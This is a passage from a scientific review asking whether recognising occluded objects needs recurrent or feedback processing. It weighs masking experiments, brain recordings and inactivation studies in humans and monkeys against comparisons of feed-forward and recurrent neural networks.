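Tang and colleagues also tested five feed-forward networks published between 2012 and 2015, mainly AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. They trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's features for whole objects and tested it on fragments of other objects from the same categories. It did much better than chance, but worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. The other four networks, which included the much deeper ResNet50, led to the same conclusion.

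This comparison can't separate the two explanations in dispute, because the networks had neither feedback nor training on the fragments. Tang and colleagues left fragments out of the training on purpose, because they considered it unfair to compare models trained on hidden objects with models trained only on whole ones. They also argue that people can recognize partly hidden shapes that are unfamiliar and that they have never seen hidden before. But those people had spent their lives looking at other half-hidden things and may have learned something general about missing parts. Training AlexNet further on the 325 whole objects didn't help, which is unsurprising, since whole objects provide no practice with missing parts.

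The researchers then added recurrent connections to the last layer of AlexNet before its output, turning the layer's 4,096 units into a Hopfield network, the kind of attractor network that completed the mug earlier. They set the recurrent weights using only whole objects, each of which became an attractor. The fragments of an object produced a starting state, and the network ran until no unit changed sign. Accuracy rose to 57%, a significant improvement on AlexNet alone. As the network ran, its pattern of errors across objects also came to resemble people's.

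To imitate backward masking, Tang and colleagues replaced the picture's signal in their model with the mask's after a set number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask came after 256 steps and 37% when it came after two. People's accuracy also falls when the mask comes sooner, though Tang and colleagues say they can't convert steps into milliseconds. They put the extra delay for partly visible objects at about 50 ms, which hardly leaves time for 256 steps even within one brain area.

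Some of the recurrent network's improvement may also have come from stored information rather than recurrence. The network had one attractor for each whole object, so it seems to have stored complete versions of the objects in the test, while the classifier on AlexNet's features had not been trained on those objects. The model shows that an attractor network can recover a hidden object and that a mask can interrupt the recovery, but it doesn't show that a feed-forward network with the same information would fail. Tang and colleagues say they don't rule out a feed-forward solution.

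### Children of three to five

Young children provide a different kind of test because they have seen far fewer objects than adults, and fewer than many networks. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five on outlines of objects. One group saw complete outlines, a second saw distorted contours, and a third saw contours with parts deleted. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 ms, with a mask before and after it, and the child chose between two possible objects.

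Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did better than chance with complete outlines at every speed, but with distorted outlines only at 200 ms and with deleted contours only at 250 ms. Children who succeed at 200 ms should also succeed with a longer look, so these gaps are probably due to the small groups. Each condition had about 42 children, or about 14 of each age if the ages were evenly spread. *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper that followed, makes the stronger claim that children as young as three succeed at 100 ms with sparse and disrupted images.

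The conference paper also separates the effects of recurrence and visual experience by training feed-forward and recurrent versions of a brain-inspired network on two image sets. One was ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs. The other was a stylised version of ecoset, with the photographs redrawn in varied artistic styles so that texture is a less reliable cue to what an object is.

Recurrent versions generally did better than feed-forward ones, and networks trained on stylised images generally did better than those trained on ordinary photographs. A recurrent network with 55 million weights, trained on ecoset, also matched or beat ConvNeXt, a feed-forward network with 198 million weights trained on about 14 million images. Ayzenberg and Lourenco conclude that recurrence and varied experience both matter, but that neither is enough. Their models matched the youngest children only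 at the fastest presentation speeds or with deleted contours, and rarely matched four- or five-year-olds.

According to the 2025 paper, more experience can close the gap. The models that matched the children had received more examples of objects than a child could ever see. Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025) says that only these models performed better than the children, and quotes Ayzenberg calling the human visual system "far more data efficient than current AI". On this evidence, recurrence can't be the only way to reach a child's accuracy on broken outlines, but it may reduce the number of examples needed, which is the learning benefit that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte proposed.

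The children's results are less informative about whether the children themselves used feedback. They saw every outline with masks, so there is no unmasked accuracy to show how much masking affected their performance. Researchers also disagree about whether a mask at 100 ms leaves time for feedback, so the children may or may not have used it.

### People without mental images

People with aphantasia can't voluntarily form mental images, although they recognise objects such as a mug without difficulty. Picturing an object probably depends on signals from higher to lower visual areas, so aphantasia might reveal what those signals contribute to recognition.

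In the conference poster *Recurrent processing in Aphantasia*, Loo and Buchsbaum (2024) say they originally expected a mask that disrupts feedback to hardly affect people with aphantasia, who might make little use of feedback. Instead, the mask disrupted people with aphantasia more than it did the comparison group.

The journal paper *Fragile recurrent processing in Aphantasia* (Loo and Buchsbaum, 2026) had 31 people with aphantasia and 41 without categorise partly hidden objects, with or without a noise mask, at stimulus onset asynchronies (SOAs) from 25 to 150 ms. Averaged over all SOAs, the mask reduced accuracy more for people with aphantasia (p = 0.039). At 25 ms, it lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for the others. The researchers treated 25 ms as the most important condition, but they couldn't show that the difference between the groups depended on SOA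 (p = 0.14). At 25 ms, this difference was reliably larger for hidden objects than for whole ones.

Loo and Buchsbaum conclude that recurrent processing in aphantasia is intact but easier to disrupt. Their results also fit another interpretation. The two groups did about equally well with a mask, but the people with aphantasia did better without one. If masked accuracy reflects the first sweep and the drop in accuracy from masking reflects what later processing adds, then later processing added more in people with aphantasia, which would make it more productive rather than more fragile. The size of the drop alone is a poor guide to how well someone's feedback works, because a small drop would have been a sign of weak feedback under the original prediction, while a large one is a sign of fragile feedback under the published interpretation.

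### What a mask interrupts

All these interpretations assume that a mask spares the first feed-forward sweep. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, writing that a mask affects recurrent activity related to the image but not feed-forward activity. Their recordings are a partial check on it. They showed people 24 everyday objects, followed by a mask either 17 ms or 600 ms after the object disappeared, and used electrical signals from the scalp to identify which object each person had seen. They could identify the object from about 70 ms in both conditions, and the early mask made this harder only from 110 ms onwards.

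Some of that agreement was inevitable. If an image takes 70 ms to affect the recordings, a mask that starts at least 17 ms after the image can't affect them before 87 ms. The processing that the mask interrupts from 110 ms onwards needn't be recurrent, either. A neuron in V1 keeps responding to an image after its first few spikes, and those later spikes also travel forwards. DiCarlo and colleagues' readout of object identity from IT counts spikes over about 50 ms. If the mask starts 25 ms after the image, responses to it would begin to reach IT halfway through that period, so the mask would disrupt even a purely feed-forward readout.

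Inhibition is the main alternative to interrupted feedback as an explanation of masking. In this account, neurons that respond to the mask suppress neurons that respond to the image, so less of the image's signal gets through. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* (2025) cites recordings in which a mask reduced the response of neurons in macaque area V4 to a target, even when mask and target didn't overlap. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* (2012) builds on a simulated network that separates a figure from its background using only feed-forward processing, though researchers often cite this task as proof of feedback.

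Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, review the anatomy and physiology of feedback, argue that these limit what feedback could contribute to masking, and propose a feed-forward model of masking instead. In their view, the need to direct attention could by itself explain why the visual system has so many feedback connections.

Wyatte and colleagues reply to an older version of the feed-forward account, in which the mask's signal travels through a faster channel, catches up with the image's signal and inhibits it. They say there is little neural evidence for this kind of inhibition between channels, and that researchers devised the account for metacontrast, in which the mask surrounds the target without touching it. Their own masks covered the same area as the object, so inhibition from neighbouring places should matter less.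 This is a reasonable answer to the fast-channel theory, but it doesn't address the simpler possibility that the mask replaces the later part of the forward signal.

The two main accounts may also both be right. Silverstein (2015), in *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, simulated the visual cortex and concluded that inhibition and interrupted feedback could both contribute to masking. The two accounts also overlap. If neurons inhibit their neighbours through lateral connections, that inhibition is recurrent, even when it acts on a feedforward signal.

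Researchers can also test the assumption that masked vision is mostly feed-forward by comparing it with feed-forward networks. In *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation Make Object Recognition Harder* (2016), 89 people sorted masked pictures of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals that varied in position, size and angle. People and two feed-forward networks largely agreed on which kinds of variation were hardest. This fits the assumption, but people might agree with the networks just as well without a mask.

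### Whether harder images need feedback to suffer more

In most of these studies, masks impaired recognition of degraded images more than clear ones. Rajaei and colleagues used masking alongside brain recordings and also concluded that recurrent processing plays a major role in recognising hidden objects. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) cites masking studies as evidence for the same view. But masks could also impair recognition of degraded images more in a system without any feedback between visual areas.

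Suppose the first sweep delivers a noisy signal about which of two objects is present, and a decision stage adds up that signal for as long as it lasts. After a time *T*, the total has a mean of μT and a standard deviation of σ√T, where μ is the strength of the evidence and σ is the noise. The probability of a correct choice is

P(correct) = Φ(μ√T / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 when there is no evidence towards 1 when there is plenty. Suppose the signal lasts 200 ms without a mask, and a mask cuts it to 50 ms. A quarter of the time means half of √T, so the mask halves the value inside the brackets for every image:

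| Image | μ√T/σ without mask | μ√T/σ with mask | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 2 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.3 |
| Degraded | 1 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| Almost invisible | 0.1 | 0.05 | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 |

The mask acts the same way on all three images, but it reduces accuracy more than six times as much for the degraded image as for the clear one. This is because the clear image provides more evidence than the decision needs, while the almost invisible one provides little for the mask to remove. The decision stage has to keep a running total of the evidence, which is a minimal form of recurrence, but no signal returns to the visual areas and nothing fills in the missing parts of the image.

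Wyatte and colleagues considered a related objection, that accuracy on clear images was too close to its ceiling to fall. They replied that the mask did reduce it significantly. They added that a recurrent system should produce something like a ceiling, because it finishes processing a clear image before the mask arrives, while a feed-forward model shouldn't benefit from extra time. That last claim holds for a network that computes a fixed answer from a fixed image, but not for noisy neurons, because adding up a noisy signal for longer averages out the noise. Their own simulation shows the value of averaging, since taking a majority vote over seven slightly shifted versions of each picture raised the model's accuracy by 3 to 4%.

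Wyatte and colleagues' results with faint pictures also count against a special role for pattern completion. Lowering a picture's contrast weakens every part of it without removing any, yet the mask still impaired recognition of faint pictures more than clear ones. They explain this as feedback amplifying a weak signal, but the mask would have the same effect if weak evidence took longer to add up.

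A better test would compare images that people recognise equally well without a mask. In the calculation above, two such images have the same value of μ√T/σ, so they should also be equally easy to recognise with a mask. If masks still reduced recognition of hidden objects more than faint ones, that would suggest that hidden objects need processing that faint ones don't. Tang and colleagues' correlation comes closest to this test. After allowing for image difficulty, they still found that the pictures most vulnerable to masks produced later brain responses, which is the best evidence from masking that some images need more processing time than their difficulty alone would predict. But the correlation is based on two electrodes, and Tang and colleagues say that the delay could come from lateral connections, feedback from higher areas or both.

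## Brain recordings and interventions that separate early from late processing

Masking can show that people need more time to recognise some images, but not what their brains do with that time. Brain recordings show when information about an object appears in neural activity and, less precisely, where. In intervention studies, researchers switch off part of the brain and measure how recognition changes.

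### When an object becomes readable

Decoding means training a classifier to use someone's brain activity to identify what they are looking at. If the classifier succeeds with signals from 100 ms after the image appeared but not with signals from 60 ms, information about the object became readable between those times.

Rajaei and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons with sensors around the head. Fifteen people saw a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms. Black circles covered 60% or 80% of the object, or appeared in the picture without covering it. For each millisecond, they trained a classifier on readings from 306 sensors to tell two of the objects apart, and tested it on held-out trials. They then averaged the accuracy over all six pairs of objects. Guessing would give 50%.

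The onset of decoding is the first moment when accuracy rises significantly above 50% and stays there for at least 10 ms. The peak is the moment of highest accuracy. Covering 60% of an object delayed the onset from 79 to 123 ms and the peak from 139 to 199 ms. Because the first sweep reaches higher visual areas by about 100 ms, Rajaei and colleagues attribute these delays of 44 and 60 ms to recurrent processing.

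A late onset can also result from a weak signal. Suppose decoding accuracy starts to rise at 70 ms, climbs in a straight line for 60 ms, and becomes significant once it is 2 percentage points above chance. If it climbs by 20 points in total, it reaches significance at 70 + 60 × 2/20 = 76 ms. If it climbs by only 4 points, it reaches significance at 70 + 60 × 2/4 = 100 ms. The measured onset moves by 24 ms although the brain's timing hasn't changed. Both curves still peak at 130 ms, so a delayed peak is better evidence of slower processing.

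The delay in the peak is also more certain. Rajaei and colleagues estimated the spread of each latency by leaving out one person at a time, which gave 3 and 15 ms for the two onsets and 1 and 3 ms for the two peaks. But any two of these groups of 14 share 13 people, so their latencies vary far less than those of separate groups would. The usual correction multiplies the spread by (n − 1)/√n, or about 3.6 for 15 people, which raises the uncertainty to about 11 and 54 ms for the onsets and 4 and 11 ms for the peaks. The correction is rough for a measure that depends on a threshold, but it suggests that the 60 ms delay in the peak is reliable and that the 44 ms delay in the onset may not be.

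With 80% of the object covered, the classifier never did significantly better than chance, although people still categorised the objects better than chance. The brain can therefore hold information that MEG does not detect.

### Training at one moment and testing at another

Researchers can also train a classifier on brain activity from one moment and test it on activity from all the others. If it works only at times close to the one it was trained on, the pattern of activity changes quickly, as it would if each stage passed its result to the next. If it works over a wide range of times, the pattern persists or returns, which suggests recurrent processing.

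For whole objects, Rajaei and colleagues found that classifiers worked only near their training time until decoding peaked at about 140 ms. For occluded objects, decoding was weak between 100 and 150 ms, and then classifiers worked across a wide range of times around the 199 ms peak. This fits a network with loops, but the pattern could also persist because the brain is holding an answer it has already reached.

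The researchers used the same method to check whether occlusion had only weakened the signal. They trained classifiers on whole objects and tested them on occluded ones, then did the reverse. A weaker signal should make decoding more accurate in one direction than in the other. Instead, the times at which the classifiers worked shifted, and swapping the training and test images reversed the shift. The researchers concluded that occlusion slowed processing, which agrees with the delayed peak.

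On half the trials, a mask started 51 ms after the image. The mask did not significantly affect the decoding of whole objects. When 60% of the object was covered, decoding with the mask never rose significantly above chance, and between 185 and 237 ms it was lower than decoding without the mask. In a separate test of 16 people, the mask likewise reduced accuracy only when the objects were occluded.

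Fifteen people may be too few to reveal a small effect on whole objects. In recordings from 31 people, Xie and colleagues found that an early mask reduced decoding of objects in plain view. Those objects had natural backgrounds, which may also help explain the different result. Late processing probably contributes to recognising ordinary images too, even if people depend on it less.

### Two models compared with the recordings

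Rajaei and colleagues next asked which kind of network best matched the recordings. For each pair of images, they measured how much a network's responses differed and how much the MEG signals differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that images that produce similar responses in the network also tend to produce similar responses in the brain.

For whole objects, the feed-forward AlexNet matched people's accuracy and their MEG signals. For occluded objects, it was less accurate than people and its correlation with the MEG signals was not significant. A hierarchical recurrent ResNet reached human accuracy on occluded objects and correlated with the signals, most strongly at 182 ms. The two networks explained activity between 80 and 150 ms about equally well, but after 150 ms only the recurrent ResNet explained activity that the other network did not.

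However, this recurrent model is the standard 152-layer ResNet redrawn as five layers with loops. The researchers acknowledge that it is functionally equivalent to a deep feed-forward network, and think its main advantage over AlexNet is the number of non-linear operations. It needed 13 recurrent steps to match people at 60% occlusion and 43 at 80%. The comparison therefore supports the idea that recognizing occluded objects takes more computational depth, but it can't show that the depth has to come from recurrence.

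### Images that defeated AlexNet

Rajaei and colleagues decided in advance to study occlusion, whereas Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, used a network's failures to select images. They showed 88 people and two macaques 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. The pictures included computer-generated objects on cluttered backgrounds, objects with hidden or missing parts, and ordinary photographs. After seeing a picture for 100 ms, the viewer chose which of two objects it had contained.

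They scored each image with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well an observer tells objects apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An observer who picks an object on 84% of the trials that show it and on 16% of those that don't has a d′ of about 2. An observer with rates of 60% and 40% has a d′ of about 0.5. The researchers called an image a challenge image if the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than that of a classifier trained on AlexNet's features, which is roughly the difference between these two observers. They called it a control image if the monkeys' d′ and the classifier's differed by no more than 0.4. They found 266 challenge images and 149 control images.

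They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT and decoded the object separately in each 10 ms interval. Their main measure was the object solution time, the moment when decoding became as accurate as the monkeys' choices. The median was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

Several checks make simpler explanations for this 30 ms delay less likely. IT neurons started responding to both kinds of image within 0.17 ms of each other. They also fired about 17% more strongly to challenge images at around 150 ms, so the signal wasn't weak. When the researchers equalised basic properties such as brightness and contrast, a delay of about 24 ms remained. The delay was 28 ms when the monkeys viewed the images without doing a task, and 34 ms in monkeys that had never trained on the task, though the 34 ms figure was measured at a lower level of decoding accuracy.

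In a further experiment, the monkeys saw images for 34 to 267 ms, each followed immediately by a mask. At the shorter durations, they did significantly worse on challenge images than on controls. The gap in d′ was 0.81 at 67 ms and had disappeared at 267 ms. The two sets were matched for how well primates recognise them, so lost visual evidence alone can't easily explain why masks affected challenge images more. Even without masks, though, the monkeys took about 12 ms longer to respond to challenge images, so the matching isn't perfect.

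Occlusion, object size and distance from the centre of gaze predicted the solution times weakly, so the brain does not use the extra time only for hidden objects. The gap between the monkeys' performance and AlexNet's predicted the solution times better, with a correlation of 0.44.

### Deep networks also predict the late responses

Kar et al. found that AlexNet's features predicted 44% of the explainable variance in monkey IT neurons' activity between 90 and 110 ms after an image appeared. The figure had fallen below 20% by the time the correct answer for many of the challenge images was present in IT activity. AlexNet therefore approximates the early IT response much better than the later one.

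Much deeper feed-forward networks, including ResNet-101, predicted the late responses significantly better, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. They also recognised many of the images that AlexNet had failed to recognise. The images they still failed on had even longer solution times in the monkeys.

CORnet, a network with recurrent connections within each of its four areas, also predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did. Its first two passes best matched early IT activity, and its third and fourth passes best matched late activity. This match in timing is better evidence for recurrence than a high overall score. But the very deep networks also succeeded, so predicting late IT activity does not require a recurrent model. Kar et al. suggest that extra layers partly approximate what the brain does more efficiently with recurrent circuits, as the unrolling argument implies.

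If extra layers stand in for recurrence, they should help most when the brain has time for late processing. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability* using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals from the scalp. Sixty-two people sorted pictures of birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases on plain or complex backgrounds, with and without masks. The researchers also trained ten copies each of ResNets with 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers and measured how well the networks predicted the EEG signals.

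Without a mask, people categorised objects almost perfectly on every background, as the 34-layer network did. With a mask, their accuracy fell as the background became more complex, as the 10-layer network's did. This seems to fit the idea that a mask removes computational depth.

The brain signals fit this explanation less well. The researchers expected all the networks to predict masked activity equally well, because the mask should have stopped the processing that extra layers imitate. But networks with at least 10 layers predicted activity better than the smaller ones, both with and without a mask. With a mask, their advantage appeared at around 90 to 122 ms and again at 174 to 237 ms. This second period is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which states that the later increase for deeper networks appeared only without a mask.

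Increasing depth beyond 10 layers also improved the predictions at only a few moments, and the 34-layer network did not differ significantly from the 18-layer one on unmasked trials. In the 34-layer network, the layers after the ninth helped it recognise objects but did not improve its EEG predictions. All the networks fell far short of the best score that the noise in the recordings would allow. Loke and colleagues suggest that better models need other kinds of recurrence, such as signals that inhibit or multiply activity instead of adding to it.

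They also conclude that brain activity is purely feed-forward until about 98 ms, when masking first affected how well a network predicted that activity. But these comparisons started at about 90 ms, so they could hardly have found a much earlier effect. Since feedback can reach a neighbouring area in about 10 ms, no single moment cleanly separates feed-forward from recurrent activity.

### Where the late signals come from

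Rajaei and colleagues think that occluded objects mainly engage local recurrent connections. From 110 to 200 ms, the most informative sensors stayed over the same part of the left temporal lobe, and earlier studies suggest that feedback from the prefrontal cortex becomes prominent only after 200 ms. But MEG sensors locate activity only roughly, and the researchers don't rule out long-range feedback.

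Recordings from individual neurons give some support to feedback from more distant brain areas. Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects*, recorded from monkeys telling shapes apart. Neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, responded more strongly to occluded shapes than to whole ones, while neurons in visual area V4 did the opposite. Many V4 neurons had two peaks of activity, and the second began after the prefrontal neurons had started to respond. V4 neurons distinguished occluded shapes better during this second peak. A model with feedback from the prefrontal cortex to V4 reproduced the pattern, though timing alone can't prove that the prefrontal responses caused the second peak.

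Late activity may also do something other than strengthen the right answer. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports recordings from monkeys that viewed faces with the parts in normal or impossible positions, such as a single eye in the middle. The pictures were chosen to produce almost equally strong first responses in the rear part of IT. Of 115 recording sites there, 66% responded more strongly to the normal arrangements between 60 and 90 ms, but only 34% did between 100 and 130 ms.

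Further forward in IT, neurons developed a preference for normal faces and kept it. Feed-forward models with local inhibition and adaptation couldn't reproduce this combination, but a model in which each stage signals the difference between its input and the next stage's prediction could. On this account, neurons in the rear of IT respond less to a normal face because the higher stage has already predicted it, which resembles explaining away. But the experiment used rearranged faces, not hidden ones, so it doesn't show that the brain handles occlusion in the same way.

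Changing the viewing time is another way to separate early from late activity. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports MEG recordings from people watching very fast streams of images. With shorter viewing times, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, but information about the object's category peaked later. The researchers interpret this as recurrent processing taking longer when the first wave carries less information. They traced the recurrent activity to early visual cortex by combining MEG with functional MRI, which locates activity through changes in blood oxygen.

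Xie and colleagues also combined data on the timing and location of brain activity. They trained classifiers on trials with an early mask and tested them on trials with a late one, and vice versa. From about 120 ms, these classifiers were much less accurate than those trained and tested on the same kind of trial, and the gap was largest at 200 ms. The mask therefore changed how the brain represented the object, as well as how clearly it did so.

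Functional MRI in 27 people showed changes in both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a higher area that responds to objects. Xie and colleagues date the effects to around 100 ms in early visual cortex, and to around 175 and 300 ms in the higher area. When late processing was intact, activity in the higher area also corresponded to later layers of AlexNet, which detect more complex features. They conclude that recurrence helps to build these features. However, an early mask also triggers its own activity while the brain is still responding to the object, which could distort the object's activity pattern even if feedback were intact.

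### Switching off part of the brain

In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) directly tested whether this prefrontal area matters for the challenge images. They inactivated parts of it with drugs and recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects. If IT depends on prefrontal signals, the inactivation should degrade its late activity and impair recognition of the images it solves late.

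The results matched this prediction. In MIT's account of the study, Kar says both the monkeys' behaviour and their IT activity deteriorated, "but more so for certain specific images". These were the images that feed-forward models had done poorly on and that IT had taken longer to solve in the 2019 experiment. Kar and DiCarlo also report that the monkeys' IT activity and choices became more like those of purely feed-forward models.

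*Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* describes a large loss for late-solved images and almost none for early-solved ones, but Kar's own wording implies some loss for both. If both were affected, part of the effect could be a general impairment that affects harder images more, because the prefrontal cortex also contributes to attention, memory and decisions. A fault in decision-making alone wouldn't explain the deterioration in IT, though reduced attention might. The experiment shows that normal recognition in monkeys depends on an area beyond the ventral visual stream, but it doesn't identify what the returning signals contain.

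Kirchberger and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, used light to silence V1 at different delays after an image appeared. The mice needed the later phase of V1 activity to separate a figure from its background. Silencing, like masking, also cuts off V1's later forward signals, so this result alone doesn't prove a need for feedback. But silencing higher visual areas weakened the difference between V1's responses to figure and background, which is direct evidence that feedback contributes to this difference. Separating a figure from its background is simpler than recognising a half-hidden object, and mice may do it differently from people.

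A magnetic pulse through the skull can briefly disrupt activity in the human brain. Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Two Phases of V1 Activity for Visual Recognition of Natural Images*, applied single pulses over early visual cortex while volunteers decided whether a photograph showed a bird or a mammal. Pulses at 100 and 220 ms after the image impaired recognition. The gap suggests that early visual cortex contributes twice, first when the signals arrive and again after higher areas have responded. But a pulse can also affect connected areas, so the later effect needn't come only from disrupted feedback to early visual cortex.

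These interventions provide stronger evidence than masking that brains use late processing, including feedback, for difficult images. They don't show whether a machine needs feedback for the same images, because engineers can add layers to a network, whereas a monkey's brain has a fixed set of visual areas. The deeper networks that Kar et al. tested also differed from AlexNet in many ways besides depth, so to find out what recurrence adds to a machine, researchers need to train networks with and without it on the same images, with comparable resources.

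## Training feed-forward and recurrent networks on the same occluded images

To compare a recurrent network fairly with a feed-forward one, researchers have to make the two alike in every other way, which is difficult. Recurrent connections add weights, and running a network for several steps adds computation and depth, so matching the two networks on one of these usually makes them differ on another.

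### Parameters, computation and depth

Spoerer and colleagues built a basic feed-forward network, B (for "bottom-up"), with two convolutional layers, a readout and 9,898 parameters (weights and constants) in all. Adding lateral connections to both layers produces BL, which has 28,330. BL might do better simply because it has more parameters, so the researchers also built B-K, a feed-forward network with filters of 5 by 5 points instead of 3 by 3 and a total of 26,794 parameters.

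B-K and BL are now similar in parameters, but BL runs for four time steps and applies its weights again at each one. The layer sizes give these totals for an image of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per image | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-K | 26,794 | 7.4 million | 3 |
| BL, run for four steps | 28,330 | 46 million | 6 |
| BL unrolled, with separate weights at every step | about 94,000 | 46 million | 6 |

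Unrolling BL into a feed-forward network without reusing weights matches BL's computation and depth but more than triples the number of parameters. A feed-forward network with similar layers could match BL on all three measures only by reusing the same weights, which would make it an unrolled version of BL.

The networks also differ in how much of the image each unit can respond to. A unit in the second layer draws on a window 8 pixels wide in B and 14 in B-K. In BL, the window reaches 20 pixels after four steps, because lateral connections bring in information from neighbouring units at each step. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that B-K gains some of the benefits of recurrence from its wider window. Some of BL's advantage may also come from its wider window.

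Whether to match the networks on parameters or depth depends on the question. Matching parameters may make sense for asking why brains are recurrent, since a skull has limited room for connections. Matching depth is more relevant to whether recognising occluded objects requires recurrence, since the rival explanation is that any additional processing would be enough.

### Early studies that matched parameters

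Spoerer and colleagues trained their networks to identify computer-drawn digits of the same font and size. In one task, 10, 30 or 50 fragments cut from other digits lay over a single digit. Because the fragments contain real digit features, they will often mislead a network that only adds up such features. In the other task, three to five whole digits overlapped and the network had to identify all of them. BT has top-down connections, BLT has both top-down and lateral ones, and B-F is a feed-forward network with twice as many filters as B.

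| Error (%) | B-F | B-K | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit, 10 fragments | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One digit, 50 fragments | 68.5 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Five overlapping digits | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

With 50 fragments, the best recurrent network made less than a third as many errors as the best feed-forward one. Parameter count can't explain the result, because the feed-forward network B-F had the most parameters, at 38,218, and did much worse than the recurrent networks. The recurrent networks' advantage was much smaller for overlapping digits, where the feed-forward B-K beat the recurrent BT.

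The researchers also gave whole digits to the networks they had trained on 50 fragments. B-K got only 0.34% of these wrong, fewer than any recurrent network, so it had learned what digits look like but had difficulty with the debris. This supports the idea that recurrence helps specifically with occlusion, but another experiment suggests otherwise. The researchers expected recurrence to give no advantage on handwritten digits covered in random noise, where no object hides part of another, but at the highest noise level BT's error was 8.7% and B-K's was 17.4%. Recurrence, or the extra processing that came with it, therefore helped with more than one kind of difficult image.

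In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (2019), Ernst, Triesch and Burwick made the scenes more realistic by placing digits at different distances and rendering a view for each eye. With four digits in front of the target and a view from one eye, BLT's error was 45.5%, compared with 51.2% for the best feed-forward network. In *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019), the same team used handwritten digits, which vary in shape, and 79 household objects. On digits, the best recurrent network's error was 8.7%, compared with 11.9% for the best feed-forward network. On household objects, the errors were 18.2% and 20.0%. These margins are small compared with the margin for 50 fragments. With views from both eyes, B-F also made slightly fewer errors on household objects than BT.

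All these feed-forward networks had only two convolutional layers. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, added a four-layer feed-forward network, B-D, with exactly as many parameters as BL. They also used new versions of the images, some with the target always in the centre and others with it in a random position. The table gives errors for a view from one eye:

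| Error (%) | B-K | B-D | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, target centred | 30.5 | 16.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Digits, random position | 42.9 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Clothing, target centred | 29.2 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Clothing, random position | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Household objects, target centred | 28.4 | 19.9 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

B-D beat every recurrent network when the target was in the centre, but did clearly worse than BL and BLT when the target could be anywhere. The result on centred targets is an exception to the abstract's claim that recurrent networks did significantly better than feed-forward ones with matched parameters.

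Ernst and colleagues suspect that B-D exploited a regularity in the centred images. The objects stood on a virtual floor, so the upper middle part of the target usually remained visible. A network that relied on that region would be using a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. But Ernst and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same kind of scene. They would need to train B-D on centred targets and test it on targets elsewhere to show that it used this cue.

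They also followed BLT's answers from step to step. In roughly 80% of test images, the first answer was correct and later steps strengthened it. In the other 20%, later steps revised the first answer. With each step, the internal state for an occluded digit tended to move closer to the typical state for the whole digit and further from those for the digits in front. In maps of which pixels influenced the answer, the average target pixel's share nearly doubled and the average occluder pixel's share fell. The network was learning to discount the occluders, but a deeper feed-forward network could do this across its layers.

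The choice of control remained unresolved. Ernst and colleagues considered B-K the fairest match for the recurrent networks. They rejected an unrolled network with separate weights because it would have far more parameters, and acknowledged that a different training procedure might remove the recurrent networks' advantage.

### Accuracy rises with depth

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang and colleagues trained 23 architectures on a harder version of the clothing task. They took small greyscale pictures of T-shirts, pullovers, bags and ankle boots, rotated and shifted them, and laid one over another so that it hid 50 to 75% of the object behind. The main task was to identify both objects. They trained the networks on 50,000 of these images and tested them on 10,000 others made from new clothing pictures.

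The smallest feed-forward network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The largest had 12 convolutional layers with four times as many units in each. The standard recurrent networks had three convolutional layers with lateral connections and learned gates that control how much of the previous state to keep. They ran for two, five or ten steps, identifying the front object at the second-to-last step and the hidden object at the last. Other versions identified the objects in reverse order or both at once, and some had top-down connections. For each architecture, the researchers tried 90 random combinations of training settings and then trained five copies with the best combination, so a poor choice of settings is less likely to explain the result.

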